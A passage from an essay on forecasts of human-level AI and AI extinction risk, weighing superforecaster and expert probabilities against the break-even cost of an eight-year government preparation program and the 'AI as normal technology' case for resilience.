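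The break-even point depends heavily on how much damage the program prevents. At 25%, the program is worthwhile if it prevents damage worth five times its cost. The required multiple is about seven at 16%, fifteen at 7%, and fifty-one at 2%.

The $1 billion comes from multiplying several guesses, for example that the worst outcome would cost $1 trillion, that human-level AI has a 1% chance of causing it if nobody prepares, and that the program would prevent one such disaster in ten. Someone who thinks the chance of disaster is 0.1% gets only $100 million, so the program isn't worth its cost at any *p*. Someone who thinks it is 10% gets $10 billion and should fund the program even if *p* is 2%. Disagreement about the chance of disaster can therefore easily affect the funding decision more than disagreement about when human-level AI will arrive.

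The example also gives little reason to hurry. Suppose the government waits two years and, if AI hasn't arrived, faces the same choice again. At 16%, the expected gain falls from $39 million to about $38 million. Two years of new evidence could easily be worth more than that. The evidence would only have to move *p* across 11% to change the decision, so it could help even if, as Ord replies, the uncertainty is very unlikely to go away before the events happen. Waiting costs more if AI becomes more likely to arrive each year, as many forecasters think it will.

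### Expecting AI without expecting disaster

In 2022, the superforecasters gave about a 75% chance that Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2100, but only a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by then. If all of that risk comes from worlds with AGI, the chance of extinction given AGI is 0.38 / 75, or about 0.5%. This estimate is approximate because 88 superforecasters answered the extinction question and only about 30 answered the one about Bostrom.

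In the follow-up survey, the organizers asked superforecasters to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction was 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200. Hadshar compares the 1% with the 0.225% they had given in the tournament for extinction caused by AI, and says that assuming AGI more than quadruples their estimate. But the later question didn't specify a cause. In the tournament, superforecasters had already put the risk of extinction from *all* causes at 1% by 2100, so assuming AGI may have changed their estimate very little.

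The teams' reasons mostly had nothing to do with when human-level AI would arrive. Some argued that killing everyone would be extremely hard to organize, because millions of people live in remote places and an AI system would gain little by hunting them down. They also argued that people would defend themselves, perhaps with the help of other AI systems. These arguments are compatible with expecting human-level AI next year.

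A different group of superforecasters gave similar answers. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* reports that they gave AGI a 40% chance by 2070 but an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI only a 1% chance by then.

People who think the danger from AI is low don't always oppose preparing for it. When the XPT's organizers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the threats to humanity's survival, superforecasters gave AI the largest share. They put nuclear war first only in one survey, when dividing $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on these threats. They were choosing only among threats, so their answers don't show that they would take money from schools or hospitals.

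Some skeptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration went further. One told the Forecasting Research Institute that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should get the same policy response as a 25% chance, because both are far too high. That skeptic accepts the second premise outright. The skeptics and the concerned group disagreed much less about the distant future. The skeptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years, through extinction, a collapse in population or widespread misery.

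### Are the low percentages real?

People may say "5%" when they mean "practically impossible", because a small round number sounds more modest than zero. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When it asked for odds instead and gave examples of rare events, such as being struck by lightning, the median was one in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

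A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* asked whether the forecasters' own estimates had the same problem. An institute employee thought those estimates were probably less affected, since many experts already held considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. The commenter replied that the effect could be a thousand times smaller and still matter a great deal. Neither had results from testing forecasters.

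Superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2030 at 0.0001%, or one in a million. This is some indirect evidence that their 1% for AGI by 2030 is not just the smallest number they are willing to give. Politeness is unlikely to explain the LEAP experts' 16%, although wording can move figures of that size, as it did in the survey of AI researchers.

It helps to compare a person's probability for AI with the probabilities they give other unlikely events. Karnofsky gave no more than a 5% chance that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat within twenty years, and the same to a very effective drug against a broad range of cancers. Someone who gives AI at least 10% and these no more than 5% is distinguishing between them, while someone who gives everything 5% probably isn't.

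The people quoted as skeptics may also be unusually open to early dates. In a discussion of Toner's essay, one commenter said that a room of leading computational physicists had recently been asked whether AI could soon do their jobs. They laughed and answered "not in our lifetimes". The commenter suggested that the physicists might not know the latest AI, but also that people in technology might not know how hard physics is.

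The objection is a good one, although we can't infer a probability from the physicists' laughter, and they were reacting to the AI of early 2025. The XPT's experts were an unusual group too. About 42% of them had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and concern about AI is common in that movement. So the first premise is true of particular groups, and we can't extend it to everyone who doubts AI.

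If we put the physicists' probability at zero and weighted it equally with the LEAP experts', *p* would fall from 16% to 8%, which is enough to reverse the decision about the eight-year program.

### Would preparing do any good?

Human-level AI might not transform anything quickly. Even the economists asked to imagine rapid progress expected growth of only 3.5% a year in the late 2040s. The forum post *Is "AI as normal technology" a misnomer?* argues, however, that systems with abilities close to ours would transform society whether or not they technically counted as AGI.

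That may well be true in the long run, but the case for preparing *now* depends on how quickly AI is adopted. If companies and governments take thirty years to adopt human-level AI, they can do much of the preparation after it arrives, so preparing early is worth less. The exceptions are harms that don't depend on wide adoption, such as one criminal group with a very capable system, which could attack a hospital's computers in the first month.

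A more general complaint is that large enough stakes can justify almost anything. In the extreme case, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging, a stranger promises you an astronomical reward in exchange for your wallet. If you decide only by multiplying the reward by the tiny chance that the promise is true, you hand over the wallet.

This can happen with AI on the superforecasters' own numbers. At a *p* of 7%, the program has a 6.6% chance of being ready when AGI arrives. Suppose AGI then has a 1% chance of causing extinction, which is generous given what they said. With eight billion people alive, that is about 5.3 million expected deaths. If we value each life at $10 million, the $100 million program only has to save ten lives on average to be worth funding, which requires about a two-in-a-million chance of preventing an extinction that would otherwise happen. Nobody can tell whether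 a testing laboratory's chance is two in a million or zero.

Some arguments for preparation start from small numbers of this kind. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* says that reasonable uncertainty should allow at least a 1% chance of superintelligence within five years. That 1% comes from the view that we can't confidently put the chance any lower, not from a measurement.

Karnofsky had rejected such reasoning before 2016, including about AI, and explained why his 10% was different. He had spent a year investigating, and would have lowered his estimate if his advisers had reported a long and varied list of unsolved problems. He also compared AI with other possible upheavals, such as very cheap clean energy and radically better manufacturing, and found few that seemed much more likely within twenty years, with pandemics as the main exception. This is a good defense of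 the probability that AI arrives, but not of the probability that a particular program works, which he treated separately. In a companion post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he called the work "a risk worth taking", without claiming confidence that it would succeed, and promised a formal review after about a year.

Narayanan and Kapoor distrust the probabilities altogether. According to Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they point out that insurers can price a policy because they have records of past accidents, but forecasters of AI risk have no comparable records. They would rather spend money on gathering evidence and on measures that help however AI develops.

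*AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, also argues that drastic measures designed for hard-to-control superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. It favors resilience, which means making society better at absorbing and recovering from whatever goes wrong. Sarma and colleagues take early dates for human-level AI more seriously but recommend something similar. They want governments to invest in technical expertise, testing and monitoring, which are valuable in many futures, without waiting for experts to agree.

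If the eight-year program's inspectors and laboratory are worth $50 million even without human-level AI, perhaps because they catch faults in ordinary software, the remaining cost is $50 million. The break-even *p* then falls from 11% to about 5%, and the superforecasters' 7% is high enough to justify the program. If the program instead does $50 million of harm by holding back useful products, its full cost is $150 million. The break-even *p* then rises to about 17.5%, and even the LEAP experts' 16% is too low to justify it.

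In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Narayanan and Kapoor explain why governments may choose the worse kind of preparation. Resilience requires governments to get better at ordinary policymaking, which is slow, and restrictions on a few AI companies are easier to justify than changes to the rest of society.

### What a skeptic's own number requires

A LEAP expert who gives human-level AI a 16% chance has to give at least 16% to anything easier. The expert also can't call preparation pointless on the grounds that human-level AI certainly won't arrive in time.

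Whether the expert should support the eight-year program depends on other estimates that the 16% doesn't include. An expert who thinks the program would prevent damage worth ten times its cost would have to explain why the money is better spent elsewhere, while one who thinks it would prevent only three times its cost could consistently oppose it. If somebody else supplies these estimates, the conclusion is partly theirs, and it is misleading to say the expert has already conceded it.

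The superforecasters of 2022 supplied some of those estimates, including a low chance of extinction and a large share of the extra money for work on AI. Erdil and the AI researchers' averaged curve give only dates. Brooks's dates imply a probability near zero for HLMI by 2036, so for him the argument fails at the first premise. He could still support the inspectors and the laboratory for what they would do about existing AI.
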